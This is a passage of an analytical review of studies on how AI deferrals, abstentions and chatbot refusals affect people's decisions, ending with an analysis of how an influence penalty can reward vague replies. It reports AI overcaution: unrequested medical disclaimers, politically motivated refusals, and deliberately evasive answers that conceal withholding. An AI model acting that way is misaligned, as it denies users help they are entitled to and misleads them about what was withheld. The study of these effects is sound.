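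Other simulations replace people with rules. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, one rule has clinicians always accept the AI's prediction for certain patients, such as the elderly, and accept it 20% of the time for everyone else. A suppressed prediction has no effect of its own under such a rule.

Both methods assume that someone who has just learned that an AI withheld its judgement in a particular case will decide as they would if there were no AI.

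### Clinicians and withheld predictions

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians read case descriptions based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each has its own standard treatment. A patient can have any combination of these, or none, so the clinicians made three diagnoses and three treatment decisions per patient, and the AI scored each condition separately.

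Every clinician treated three patients before the survey introduced the AI. The next six patients came with AI scores, and for three of the six at least one score was likely to mislead. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading ones. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold wrong predictions far more reliably than a real system. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of the total, to make the rule less perfect. Because they chose the cases for deferral this way, any harm from deferral had to come from how clinicians reacted to it.

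The researchers also tried to rule out misunderstanding. Before continuing, clinicians in the deferral group had to pick the right meaning of a deferral from three options. The two wrong options were that the tool had predicted the condition was present and that it had predicted the condition was absent. The right one was that the tool might have predicted either and was giving no input, so the clinician should make an independent assessment.

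The table covers only the conditions for which the rule withheld predictions.

| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

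Misleading predictions led clinicians to miss more necessary treatments and give more unnecessary ones. Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatments but didn't reduce the increase in missed ones. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in overall treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

In the same figures, using deferral as the zero point hides nearly all of the influence of misleading scores. Among patients who needed a treatment, clinicians gave it 69% of the time with no AI, 59% when they saw a misleading score, and 58% when the AI deferred. The misleading scores had an influence of 0.10 on these patients' treatment compared with no AI, but only 0.01 compared with deferral, because deferral had reduced treatment by about as much as the scores did.

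The results for diagnosis fit the assumption better. Diagnostic accuracy, the study's preregistered main outcome, was 63% with no AI and 62% with deferral. But accuracy can stay level while decisions change. When the AI deferred, clinicians diagnosed conditions 7 percentage points less often, both when the condition was present and when it was absent. They had become more reluctant to diagnose anything, and the extra misses roughly offset the avoided false alarms. Neither drop was statistically significant, so the main evidence against the assumption is the missed treatments.

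Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, much as people do with a missing warning. They had confirmed that a deferral didn't mean this, but they could have recognised the correct definition on one screen and forgotten it a few patients later. Or they may have shown availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia next to a deferral on heart failure may think mainly about pneumonia.

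If clinicians misread the message, better wording or training might help, but if the displayed scores draw attention away from the deferred condition, clear wording may not be enough. The system might then do better to hide all three scores whenever it defers on one. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations, because every deferral appeared beside other predictions or in a series of patients who had them.

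Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred than when there was no AI (1.27 versus 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 4), but this evidently didn't lead them to catch more of what was wrong with the patient.

Past experience with decision support tools may matter a great deal. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% with no AI to 43% with deferral. Among the 78 who had, they rose only from 35% to 37%. Experienced users may have learned that a tool's lack of an answer means little. However, the study did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced users were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Professional role probably doesn't explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician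 assistants. Age, or something associated with it, still could.

This was an online survey with a $50 gift card, and clinicians with a real patient might examine a deferred condition more carefully, or less carefully if they had less time. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference between the first and third columns of the table. But that order also brought the comparison closer to a world without the AI than most experiments get, although the invitation had mentioned decision support tools.

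Deferral still produced the most accurate treatment decisions overall. The AI's other predictions were mostly right, and clinicians who saw them in the deferral group made 83% of those decisions correctly, compared with 76% with no AI. Combining the deferred and non-deferred decisions in proportion to their number gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% with no AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral. Deferral fell short of the 79% expected from a simulation that assumed clinicians would treat the deferred conditions as they would with no AI. The shortfall consisted of missed treatments, which Jabbour and colleagues consider potentially more harmful in this illness than unnecessary ones.

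### Looking for animals in photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study, found that telling people that an AI had deferred to them made them more accurate. The experiment used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of the pictures contain no animal, because wind or heat set off the camera. An AI can discard most of the empty ones, but some animals are hard to spot because they are distant, camouflaged or half out of the frame.

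The researchers set the thresholds so that the AI deferred on about 1% of the photographs. It was right on 97.8% of those it kept and on only 57.7% of those it deferred. They then recruited 198 people online, explained the AI and deferral to them, and had them judge ten practice photographs with the AI's help. Each person went on to judge 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the AI was right about exactly half of them.

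Each participant saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions. They were told the AI's prediction, that the AI had deferred, both, or neither. Participants judged 58.4% of the photographs correctly when told neither and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Chance performance was 50%, so a gain of 3.5 points is substantial on photographs this hard.

Seeing the AI's prediction made people less accurate on average. When the AI was wrong and its prediction was the only message, people were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Correct predictions helped less than wrong ones hurt, because people tended to get the same photographs right as the AI did. They needed little help on the photographs it got right, but they were unsure about the ones it got wrong, which made them easier to sway.

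Bondi and colleagues suspect that people read a deferral as a sign that the photograph was difficult, and so concentrated harder. This is a guess, since they did not record how long people took, but it is a sensible one, because people scanning dozens of photographs of dry grass probably aren't concentrating as hard as they could.

The photographs with no message did not show how people behave without an AI, because the participants knew about the AI, had practised with it, and saw messages on three-quarters of the other photographs. Nobody told them that the AI had deferred on all 80, so someone who had just seen several photographs marked as deferred could reasonably assume that an unmarked one was easier, and look at it less carefully. Part of the 3.5-point gap may therefore be a loss on the unmarked photographs instead of a gain on the marked ones. Similarly, the stamps on some headlines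 made unstamped headlines seem more credible.

The experiment shows that announcing a deferral affects people's answers differently from leaving a blank. If the blank is the no-output baseline, the announcement's average measured influence across the photographs was at least 0.035, because at least that share of answers had to change to produce the rise in accuracy. The true figure is probably higher, because some people must also have changed from a right answer to a wrong one.

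### Why the two experiments disagree

One difference is how much the AI withheld. Each photograph raised a single question, so when the AI deferred, people saw no opinion from it at all. Each patient raised three, and the clinicians often saw the AI's opinion on one or two of them. People are more likely to read meaning into a missing opinion when they can see others beside it. The clinicians could also focus on the opinions they did see, which is how availability bias would arise.

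The experiments also used different measures. Bondi and colleagues reported the share of correct answers, without separating missed animals from imagined ones. If the announcement had made people more willing to report an animal, they would have found more of the real animals but also reported more that weren't there. In a set where half the photographs contain an animal, those two changes could have cancelled out in the share of correct answers. Similarly, if Jabbour and colleagues had reported only the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, the fall from 63% to 62% would have looked like support for the assumption.

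The participants differed as well. Lay volunteers who were barely better than chance could improve by trying harder, while clinicians who already found the cases demanding may have had less to gain from extra effort, though neither experiment tested this. Bondi and colleagues also gave their survey to two people who worked with the Serengeti photographs. Both did better when told of a deferral, but two people are too few to draw a conclusion from. The researchers doubted that their results would carry over to other tasks or to users with other levels of expertise.

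Despite the disagreement, each experiment undermines a different part of the assumption. The clinicians decided differently after a deferral than they had before any AI appeared. The volunteers knew about the AI throughout, but the announcement still changed what they did.

### The mix of cases a person receives

A deferral rule affects people through the mix of cases it sends them, as well as through the message on each one. For *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three common types of deferral system on chest X-rays in which the rarer of two categories made up 3.2% of the training examples. When the systems deferred on about 10% of all cases, they handed over between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. An AI tends to be unsure about things it has seen few examples of, so the cases people receive can look quite different from their ordinary work.

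The researchers then told 226 people that an AI had deferred 150 pictures of galaxies to them. Participants had to sort the galaxies into smooth ones, which fade gradually from the centre, and ones with visible features such as spiral arms. Some participants received an even mix, while others received a set in which nine in ten galaxies were of one type. All the pictures came from the same two pools, so only the proportions differed.

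People classified a type of galaxy less accurately when it was common. They got 72% of the smooth galaxies right in the even mix, but only 62% when nearly all were smooth. This is the reverse of a well-known problem in airport screening, where staff overlook weapons because they see so few of them. Pesenti and colleagues think that people expected a more even mix and came to doubt a long run of identical answers, as students do when the answer to five exam questions in a row is B. In the uneven groups, the longer someone had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy.

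Every participant believed that an AI had deferred the pictures, so the experiment cannot show whether the same mix of pictures would have misled people who had not been told about an AI. But it reveals another flaw in using old records, which show how people judged each case when they saw it among the usual mix of cases. A deferral rule changes that mix, so people may judge the same picture differently even if they ignore being told that an AI deferred it.

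The AI's choice of cases can also help people. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming (2025)*, a review, describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. According to Pesenti and colleagues, the experiment compared these cases with ones drawn at random, so the benefit may have come largely from giving people cases that suited them.

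### Advice that comes after an abstention

A deferral can also affect later cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing a retirement fund. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

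The AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it showed "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The researchers measured whether the participant switched to it.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 600 people, of whom 455 remained after checks on attention and understanding. They classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly as perceived experts. This group switched in response to 38.2% of recommendations when the AI had always advised and 53.3% when it had sometimes abstained. Among the other 340 people, the rate was 73.4% when the AI had always advised and fell to 68.1% when it had sometimes abstained. That fall was not statistically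 significant in the main analysis, but the difference between the two groups' responses to abstention was.

Weighting the two groups by their size gives an overall acceptance rate of 64.3% without abstentions and 64.4% with them. A designer who looked only at the average would conclude that abstaining had no effect on how people treat later advice. The opposite effects in the two groups cancel almost exactly, partly because the researchers recruited extra people at both ends of the range of financial confidence. But any population that mixes confident and unconfident users could hide opposite effects in the same way.

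Abstention seems to have kept the perceived experts from accepting the AI's advice less often over time when their first answer was wrong. Before any abstention, acceptance rates were similar in the two groups, at 57% and 61%. Later in the session, the rate had fallen to 41% among those who received advice every time and was 67% among those who had experienced an abstention.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. A confident person who receives advice has to compare it with their own opinion and decide which to trust, and may stop doing so after several rounds. When the AI abstains, they get a rest from that effort. A less confident person finds the decision itself hard, so losing the advice brings no relief. The questionnaire results fit this account. On a five-point scale of how demanding the AI was to deal with, perceived experts gave it 2.64 when it always advised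 and 2.14 when it sometimes abstained, while the others gave it 2.81 in both cases.

But in the researchers' own analysis, effort explains only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance among perceived experts. People also reported their effort after making all the decisions, so those who had accepted the advice may have remembered it as less of a burden. Irritation is another possible explanation, because the AI that always advised had disagreed with participants about three times on average before the final decisions, while the AI that abstained had disagreed only about once. The researchers found no sign that perceived experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they could check this in only 55 people.

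The wording of the instructions may also have mattered. They said that the AI would advise only when its advice was highly valuable, which encourages people to value the advice they do get. In fact, the AI abstained at random. The researchers argue against this explanation because perceived experts in the two groups behaved alike until the first abstention. An AI that abstained without giving a reason, or that admitted to being unsure, might still have had a different effect.

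This experiment had no group without an AI, so it does not test whether people decide deferred cases as they would alone. It does raise a separate problem for the last-step baseline, which scores an abstention on the fourth decision as zero even though that abstention can change how much the advice on the eighth decision influences people. For perceived experts, the same recommendation was 15 points more effective when the AI had sometimes abstained, and the measure would attribute the whole increase to the recommendation.

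### Whether a correction can restore the zero

A designer who accepts these findings might hope to keep deferral as the reference point and adjust for its effect. For a yes-or-no decision, let a be the rate of yes with no AI, s the rate when the AI defers, and m the rate after some message. Then

m − a = (m − s) + (s − a)

The left side is the change compared with a world without the AI. The first term on the right is the change compared with deferral, which is easy to observe once a system is in use. If the second term, s − a, were constant, the designer could measure it once and add it every time.

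In the clinicians' experiment, the effect of deferral varied even within one illness. Deferral lowered the rate of treatment by 11 points for patients who needed it and raised it by 1 point for those who didn't. To correct for this, the designer would have to know which patients need the treatment, and a system that could identify them would have no reason to defer. Among patients who needed the treatment, deferral lowered the rate by 13 points for clinicians new to decision support tools, but by only 2 points for those who had used them. If that difference reflects experience, the right correction would shrink as people got used to the system.

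A correction fitted to a particular task and group of users is more realistic, because people's reactions to an AI can be regular enough to forecast, at least within one task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how people respond to AI predictions in a fact-checking task and used the results to forecast how well other ways of dividing the work would perform. Their forecasts were accurate for arrangements they had not used to build their model.

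Agarwal and colleagues found it best to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and to pass the uncertain ones to people together with its prediction. But Bondi and colleagues found that people judged uncertain photographs better when they didn't see the prediction. A forecast of how people respond to deferral may therefore hold only in the setting it came from. To correct for deferral in a new setting, a designer would have to measure s − a there, which means finding comparable people who make the same decisions without the AI.

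## What people do after a refusal

When an AI defers, it leaves a case to someone who has to decide it anyway. In a refusal, the AI tells a person that it won't do what they asked. Most chatbots reply to every message with some text, and a refusal is about the least they can send. It still differs from silence, because people can learn something from it or misread it. They also still have the need that made them ask.

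A chatbot may refuse a request because it is unable to fulfill it or because its makers have forbidden it to. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a paper on how language models refuse, distinguishes these reasons, but "I can't help with that" fits both. Someone who asks about taking two medicines together and is told this may conclude that the question is too hard for the chatbot, that medical advice is off limits, or that the combination is dangerous. They might try another chatbot if they think the question was too hard, or ask a pharmacist if they think the combination is dangerous.

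Measured influence includes such changes only if they are on the list of possible decisions. Suppose people ask an app about two medicines. If the app freezes and never replies, 20% phone a pharmacist, 30% ask another chatbot, and 50% take both medicines without asking anyone. If the app refuses to answer, those shares are 20%, 50%, and 30%. If researchers record only whether people phone, the refusal's influence is 0. If they record all three options, it is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares, (0 + 0.20 + 0.20)/2 = 0.20.

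### Drawing conclusions from a refusal

If an assistant warns about dangerous combinations of medicines, its silence is reassuring, and by the same reasoning its refusal can be alarming. Suppose that 10% of combinations are dangerous, and that an assistant refuses to discuss 60% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 combinations, it refuses 60 that are dangerous and 180 that are safe, so a refusal raises the probability of danger from 10% to 25%. If an assistant refuses every question about medicines, a refusal is no evidence of danger, but a user who doesn't know that it refuses them all may still be alarmed.

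People also draw conclusions about themselves from a refusal. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the wording of chatbots' refusals and found that they open with an apology but tend to pass moral judgement on the request. She did not study how readers reacted. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied people's reactions by surveying 53 people in the United States, then interviewing six who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals.

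One user recalled feeling shame the first time a chatbot told her that she had brought up something inappropriate. Another recalled telling a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice, which he had not asked for, and that he should see a doctor. He began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. One clinician predicted that a depressed person would take a refusal as a sign that "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

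Some robotics researchers want robots' refusals to influence people's morals. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) cites earlier studies in which robots influenced people's moral norms, and recommends that robots reject unethical commands partly because of this influence. A designer who accepts that argument cannot also treat refusal as neutral.

### Whether refusals make a system look careful

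An AI that sometimes declines to answer might also seem more credible when it does answer, just as an adviser who sometimes admits to not knowing can seem more believable the rest of the time. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* with 599 people recruited online in the United States.

Each participant read 18 general-knowledge questions, on topics such as health, law and finance, with an AI's reply to each. The researchers had prepared the replies in advance and randomised their order. They divided participants into five groups. One group saw nine true answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals and two saw four, with the remaining replies split evenly between true and false. In each pair, one group was told only that the AI was unable to answer, while the other was also given a reason, either that the AI had found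 too little information or that the information conflicted.

Participants rated the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5. They rated true answers as more accurate than false ones, but the ratings did not differ between the group whose AI sometimes refused and the group whose AI never did. Participants saw refusals as a sign of low confidence, but they did not conclude that the AI was more confident about the questions it answered.

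This counts against the claim that refusals signal caution, at least if people are supposed to understand the signal without explanation. Someone who reads a refusal may learn only that the AI is unsure about that question, not how it handles others. A designer whose system answers only when it is likely to be right would probably have to tell people so.

However, the experiment does not show that people would overlook real caution. Half of the answers were false in every group, so the systems that refused were no more reliable when they answered, and trusting their answers more would have been a mistake. People who used a careful system for weeks and found out which answers were right might come to trust it more.

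The average could also hide opposite reactions, as it did in the experiment on financial advice by Wolczynski and colleagues. Nahar and colleagues looked at how strongly people want definite answers, a trait that might divide them. Those with the strongest preference were worse at telling true answers from false ones, whether or not the system refused. They also rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that sometimes refused.

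### Liking a false answer better than none

Participants in the same experiment rated their satisfaction with each reply. They were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. Refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2 out of 5.

Participants preferred a doubtful answer to none, but they had not clearly recognised the false answers as false. They rated the answers' accuracy at 3.5 on average, and rated true answers about 0.8 points higher than false ones, which puts the false answers at roughly 3.1, just above the middle of the scale.

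Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction with them rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that chance could explain. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was still slightly lower in the group that saw two explained refusals (3.21) than in the group that saw no refusals (3.38).

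Earlier work also found that bare refusals annoy people. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on tasks beyond a model's abilities and one on requests that policy forbade. Brief denials without a reason scored worst for frustration, usefulness, appropriateness and relevance. Participants generally liked denials that diverted them to something else.

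Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, added a style that conceals the refusal. They had 480 people play a role in eight exchanges with chatbots. Each request was ambiguous, so the researchers supplied a motive. A participant asking how vaccines work might be a medical student with an assignment or someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. The chatbot answered half of the requests fully and met the others with one of four kinds of refusal. In the kind the researchers call partial compliance, the chatbot seems to cooperate but is deliberately vague. This answer is evasive because it gives the person little to act on.

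The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, that follow from the researchers' estimates.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Likely to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Evasive answer | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with a related suggestion | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
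| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.5 points and an evasive answer lowered it by 1.4. The evasive answer also did less than half as much damage on the other measures in the table. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend evasive answers as a way to keep people safe and engaged.

The transparency ratings are a reason for doubt. People rated an answer that withheld information without saying so as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason. They also thought the evasive chatbot had largely done what they asked, rating its compliance only 1.3 points below that of a full answer, compared with 4.2 points below for a flat refusal. Many participants apparently did not notice that anything was missing. They were playing a role and had no use for the information. Someone who needs to know whether two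 medicines are safe together could read a vague paragraph about drug interactions, feel satisfied, and never phone the pharmacist.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that a chatbot's behaviour shapes what people think it ought to do. The style of reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the motive alone explained less than 0.1%. But participants were judging the reply, so it is unsurprising that its style mattered. The finding doesn't show that a refusal changes anyone's opinion of the request.

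### From ratings to actions

None of these ratings record what people did next. The participants in both experiments read replies written in advance, so they could not reword a question and get a new answer. Nobody tracked whether they looked for the information elsewhere. A refusal can also work despite a low rating, since a person may resent being sent to a doctor and still go.

Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI-generated character made up answers to 52% of the questions it should have declined because it had no basis for answering them. When it made up an answer, people were more likely to get the question wrong, and they accepted the invented answer more than half the time. So a false answer that people like better than a refusal can also mislead them.

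The interviews by Tang and colleagues include a few first-hand accounts of what people do after a refusal. One woman used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance, and when she shared her thoughts about a prayer, it once replied that it could not break curses. After refusals like this she turned to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which gave her some guidance, though not as deep as she wanted. ChatGPT's refusals did not leave her without AI advice, which is the complication Armstrong and O'Rourke foresaw for question-answering systems.

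Referrals to human help had mixed results. One man became angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek assistance, but later decided that it had been right and wished he had listened sooner. He thought it helped that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. A woman with a disability was reluctant to call 988, the American crisis line, because it had once checked her location and because calls can bring police to the door. The man who had been chatting about alcohol felt "infantilized" by the advice to see a doctor, which he said he could have thought of himself. Whether a referral leads someone to care may depend partly on what help they can reach and trust.

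Six volunteers are too few to show how common any of these reactions is, and people with a striking story may have been more willing to take part. The larger survey asked people to rate the psychological impact of refusals in written scenarios, drawn mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, but did not record what people did after a refusal. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint.

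A person can also ask the same chatbot again. One of the interviewed users preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because she could at least tell from a blunt refusal that something she had written had set off a filter. Someone who knows this can reword the request. But people may give up after repeated refusals. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes a dead end in which a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word and the user either escalates or stops.

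People might also keep asking but disclose less. A psychologist told Tang and colleagues that when she has to report a client's suicidal intentions, the client often decides to tell her nothing more. She can usually try to repair the relationship afterwards, but she doubted that an AI could. Her example is about a human therapist, so it only suggests what might happen with a chatbot. If people react this way, the refusal's main effect will appear in later conversations, where the last-step baseline misses it.

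It would not be hard to test this directly for everyday questions. Researchers could randomly replace some of a chatbot's answers with a refusal and others with a connection error, then record who rewords the question, opens another chatbot, phones someone or gives up. The connection error would serve as the no-output baseline, though people might see it as a fault and try again. For questions about a medical emergency or suicide, such an experiment would be unethical, and researchers have mostly studied what the models write.

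### Withdrawing from talk of suicide

A chatbot can turn someone away without declining a request. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a diagnosis of depression, one per message. The order differed between clients, and participants put each disclosure in their own words. They marked whether each reply acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek help, named a specific source of help, or invited them to keep talking.

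The model was OLMo-2-32b, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. Nearly all of its replies showed empathy and encouraged the person to seek help, but only 41% named a specific source of help and 14% invited the person to continue. The invitations became rarer as the disclosures accumulated. When the latest message described past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% at the start of a conversation and 0.8% by the seventh message.

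Each message added one risk factor, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the disclosures from the effect of a longer conversation. The model might issue fewer invitations late in any conversation, even one without risk disclosures. The person would experience the same pattern in either case, but the remedy could differ. The model also became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on, so it was not ignoring what people disclosed.

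Judd and colleagues measured only the model's replies and included no patients. They argue that withdrawal could discourage people from seeking help. Their reasons are that studies of human care suggest talking directly about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, and that people who feel stigmatised tend to disclose less. This makes harm plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that their results do not directly address the effect on individuals. Most of the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed would still have a chatbot send people in crisis to human help, because they considered its other possible replies too unpredictable. One said, though, that merely providing a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them."

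The no-output baseline is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a refusal that doesn't invite the person to continue. It compares the refusal with silence, which contains no invitation either. If someone stops talking because the invitation is missing, the comparison won't show the loss, because silence would also have ended the conversation. To measure it, researchers would have to compare replies that include an invitation with otherwise similar replies that don't.

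*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests a chatbot's response to a refusal rather than a person's. A scripted user with suicidal thoughts turns down the chatbot's referral up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot keeps making it, and then changes the subject to medieval history. The test can measure how persistent a chatbot is, but it cannot show how people respond to that persistence, because the scripted user always stays and keeps writing, whereas a real person might leave after the second referral or call the number.

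### Uneven refusals on political questions

Refusals can also shape what a population knows if a model declines some subjects much more often than others. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from elsewhere. They asked each model each question in up to 100 separate conversations. The subjects included protests, dissidents and ethnic minorities, along with 30 less sensitive ones such as regulations and top leaders.

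BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. The models dated from 2023 and 2025, so current versions may behave differently.

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies to restrict political content, and Pan and Xu consider these rules a likely cause of the refusals. They checked two other explanations. If the models had absorbed gaps in censored Chinese text, the language of the question should have mattered most. But the difference between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the difference between languages, though all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. If the Chinese models had been less capable or more prone to refuse in general, the gap between them and the foreign models should have been just as wide on less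 sensitive questions, but it narrowed sharply. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that this evidence doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals, and that training data and engineering choices may contribute.

The researchers did not measure how refusals affect users. They expect the effect to depend on who is asking. Someone who already knows about a banned subject and is testing the model learns little from a refusal, while someone looking for basic facts doesn't get them. The effect should also depend on whether people ask elsewhere. A person who took the questions DeepSeek refused to GPT-4o, which refused none, would usually get an answer. But China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so many of the people most likely to meet these refusals cannot easily do this.

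A baseline of silence would also miss most of what matters about refusals. Neither a reader who gets a refusal nor one who gets no reply learns the fact, so the refusal's measured influence on their beliefs could be close to zero. This could be true even if a model refused every question about a government's critics and answered every question about its achievements. Comparing that model with one that answers both kinds of question would reveal the effect.

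The Chinese models also gave replies that looked like answers. When asked about internet censorship, one model left out the system that blocks foreign websites and said the government manages the internet according to law. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. If people react as they did in the experiments by Nahar and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, they will be more satisfied with these replies than with a refusal and have less reason to look for the answer elsewhere.

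## What a penalty for departing from silence rewards

The people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues rated an evasive answer well above an open refusal. An influence penalty gives a system a further reason to be evasive, whatever its users like. Under the penalty, a reply earns

score = benefit − λ × influence

Benefit is the reward the designer gives for a useful reply. This reward may be based on users' ratings or on a record of outcomes. Training pushes the system towards whichever reply scores highest.

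### The price of a clear warning

Suppose people are using the medicine assistant for the first time and expect nothing from it. They learn nothing from its silence, so 20% of them phone the pharmacist in both silent worlds, and zero is the right influence score for silence. Any bad incentive in this example therefore comes from the penalty itself, not from a mistake about what silence does.

Suppose the assistant can give a clear warning about a dangerous combination of medicines, remark vaguely that some medicines interact, or stay silent. The clear warning raises the share who phone to 80%, an influence of 0.60, and has a benefit of 10. The vague remark raises it to 30%, an influence of 0.10, and has a benefit of 2. Silence has no influence and no benefit. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

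| Reply | Benefit | Influence | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 18 | Score at λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warning | 10 | 0.60 | 4.0 | −0.8 | −8.0 |
| Vague remark | 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clear warning gives 8 points more benefit than the vague remark and has 0.50 more influence, so their scores tie when 0.50λ = 8, at λ = 16. The vague remark's score reaches zero at λ = 20. A designer who slowly raises λ will get clear warnings up to 16, vague remarks from 16 to 20, and silence after that, even though the medicines remain equally dangerous.

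A designer who notices the silence might try to stop it by deducting 3 points when the assistant says nothing. Silence then scores −3, and the vague remark beats it until λ = 50. The penalty doesn't change the score of the vague remark or the clear warning, so the vague remark still overtakes the clear warning at λ = 16. The vague remark now scores highest from λ = 16 to λ = 50, so the penalty has replaced silence with vagueness without bringing back any clear warnings.

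A designer can keep silence as the zero for influence and still penalize it as a poor result, because the zero for benefit is a separate choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws this distinction. Research on side effects measures impact relative to inaction, while other work judges a system's performance against a similar baseline. Kosoy, for example, proposes a baseline equal to the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

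### How the shape of the penalty matters

When the penalty is proportional to influence, the vague remark scores highest at some λ only if it gives more benefit per unit of influence than the clear warning. Here it gives 2/0.10 = 20 points per unit, against 10/0.60 ≈ 16.7 for the clear warning. If its benefit were 1 instead of 2, it would give only 10 points per unit, and the assistant would switch directly from clear warnings to silence at λ ≈ 16.7.

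The same rule covers the penalty for silence if each benefit is measured relative to the score for silence. The vague remark then gains 5/0.10 = 50 points per unit of influence, and the clear warning gains 13/0.60 ≈ 21.7. Adding 3 points to both benefits raises the vague remark's figure by 30 and the clear warning's by only 5, because the vague remark has less influence.

When benefit is measured by users' ratings, vague answers may often pass this test. If a flat refusal stands in for silence, the evasive answer in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues added about 59% as much satisfaction as a full answer did. It would therefore win at some λ whenever it had less than 59% of the full answer's influence, which should be easy for a reply designed to give people little to act on. The participants were playing a role, though, and people with a real question might be harder to please.

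A designer might prefer to square the influence, so that small effects cost almost nothing and large ones cost a lot. Suppose that benefit is proportional to influence, at b points per unit, and that the assistant can tune its wording to produce any influence x up to 0.60. The score is bx − λx², which is highest at

x = b / (2λ)

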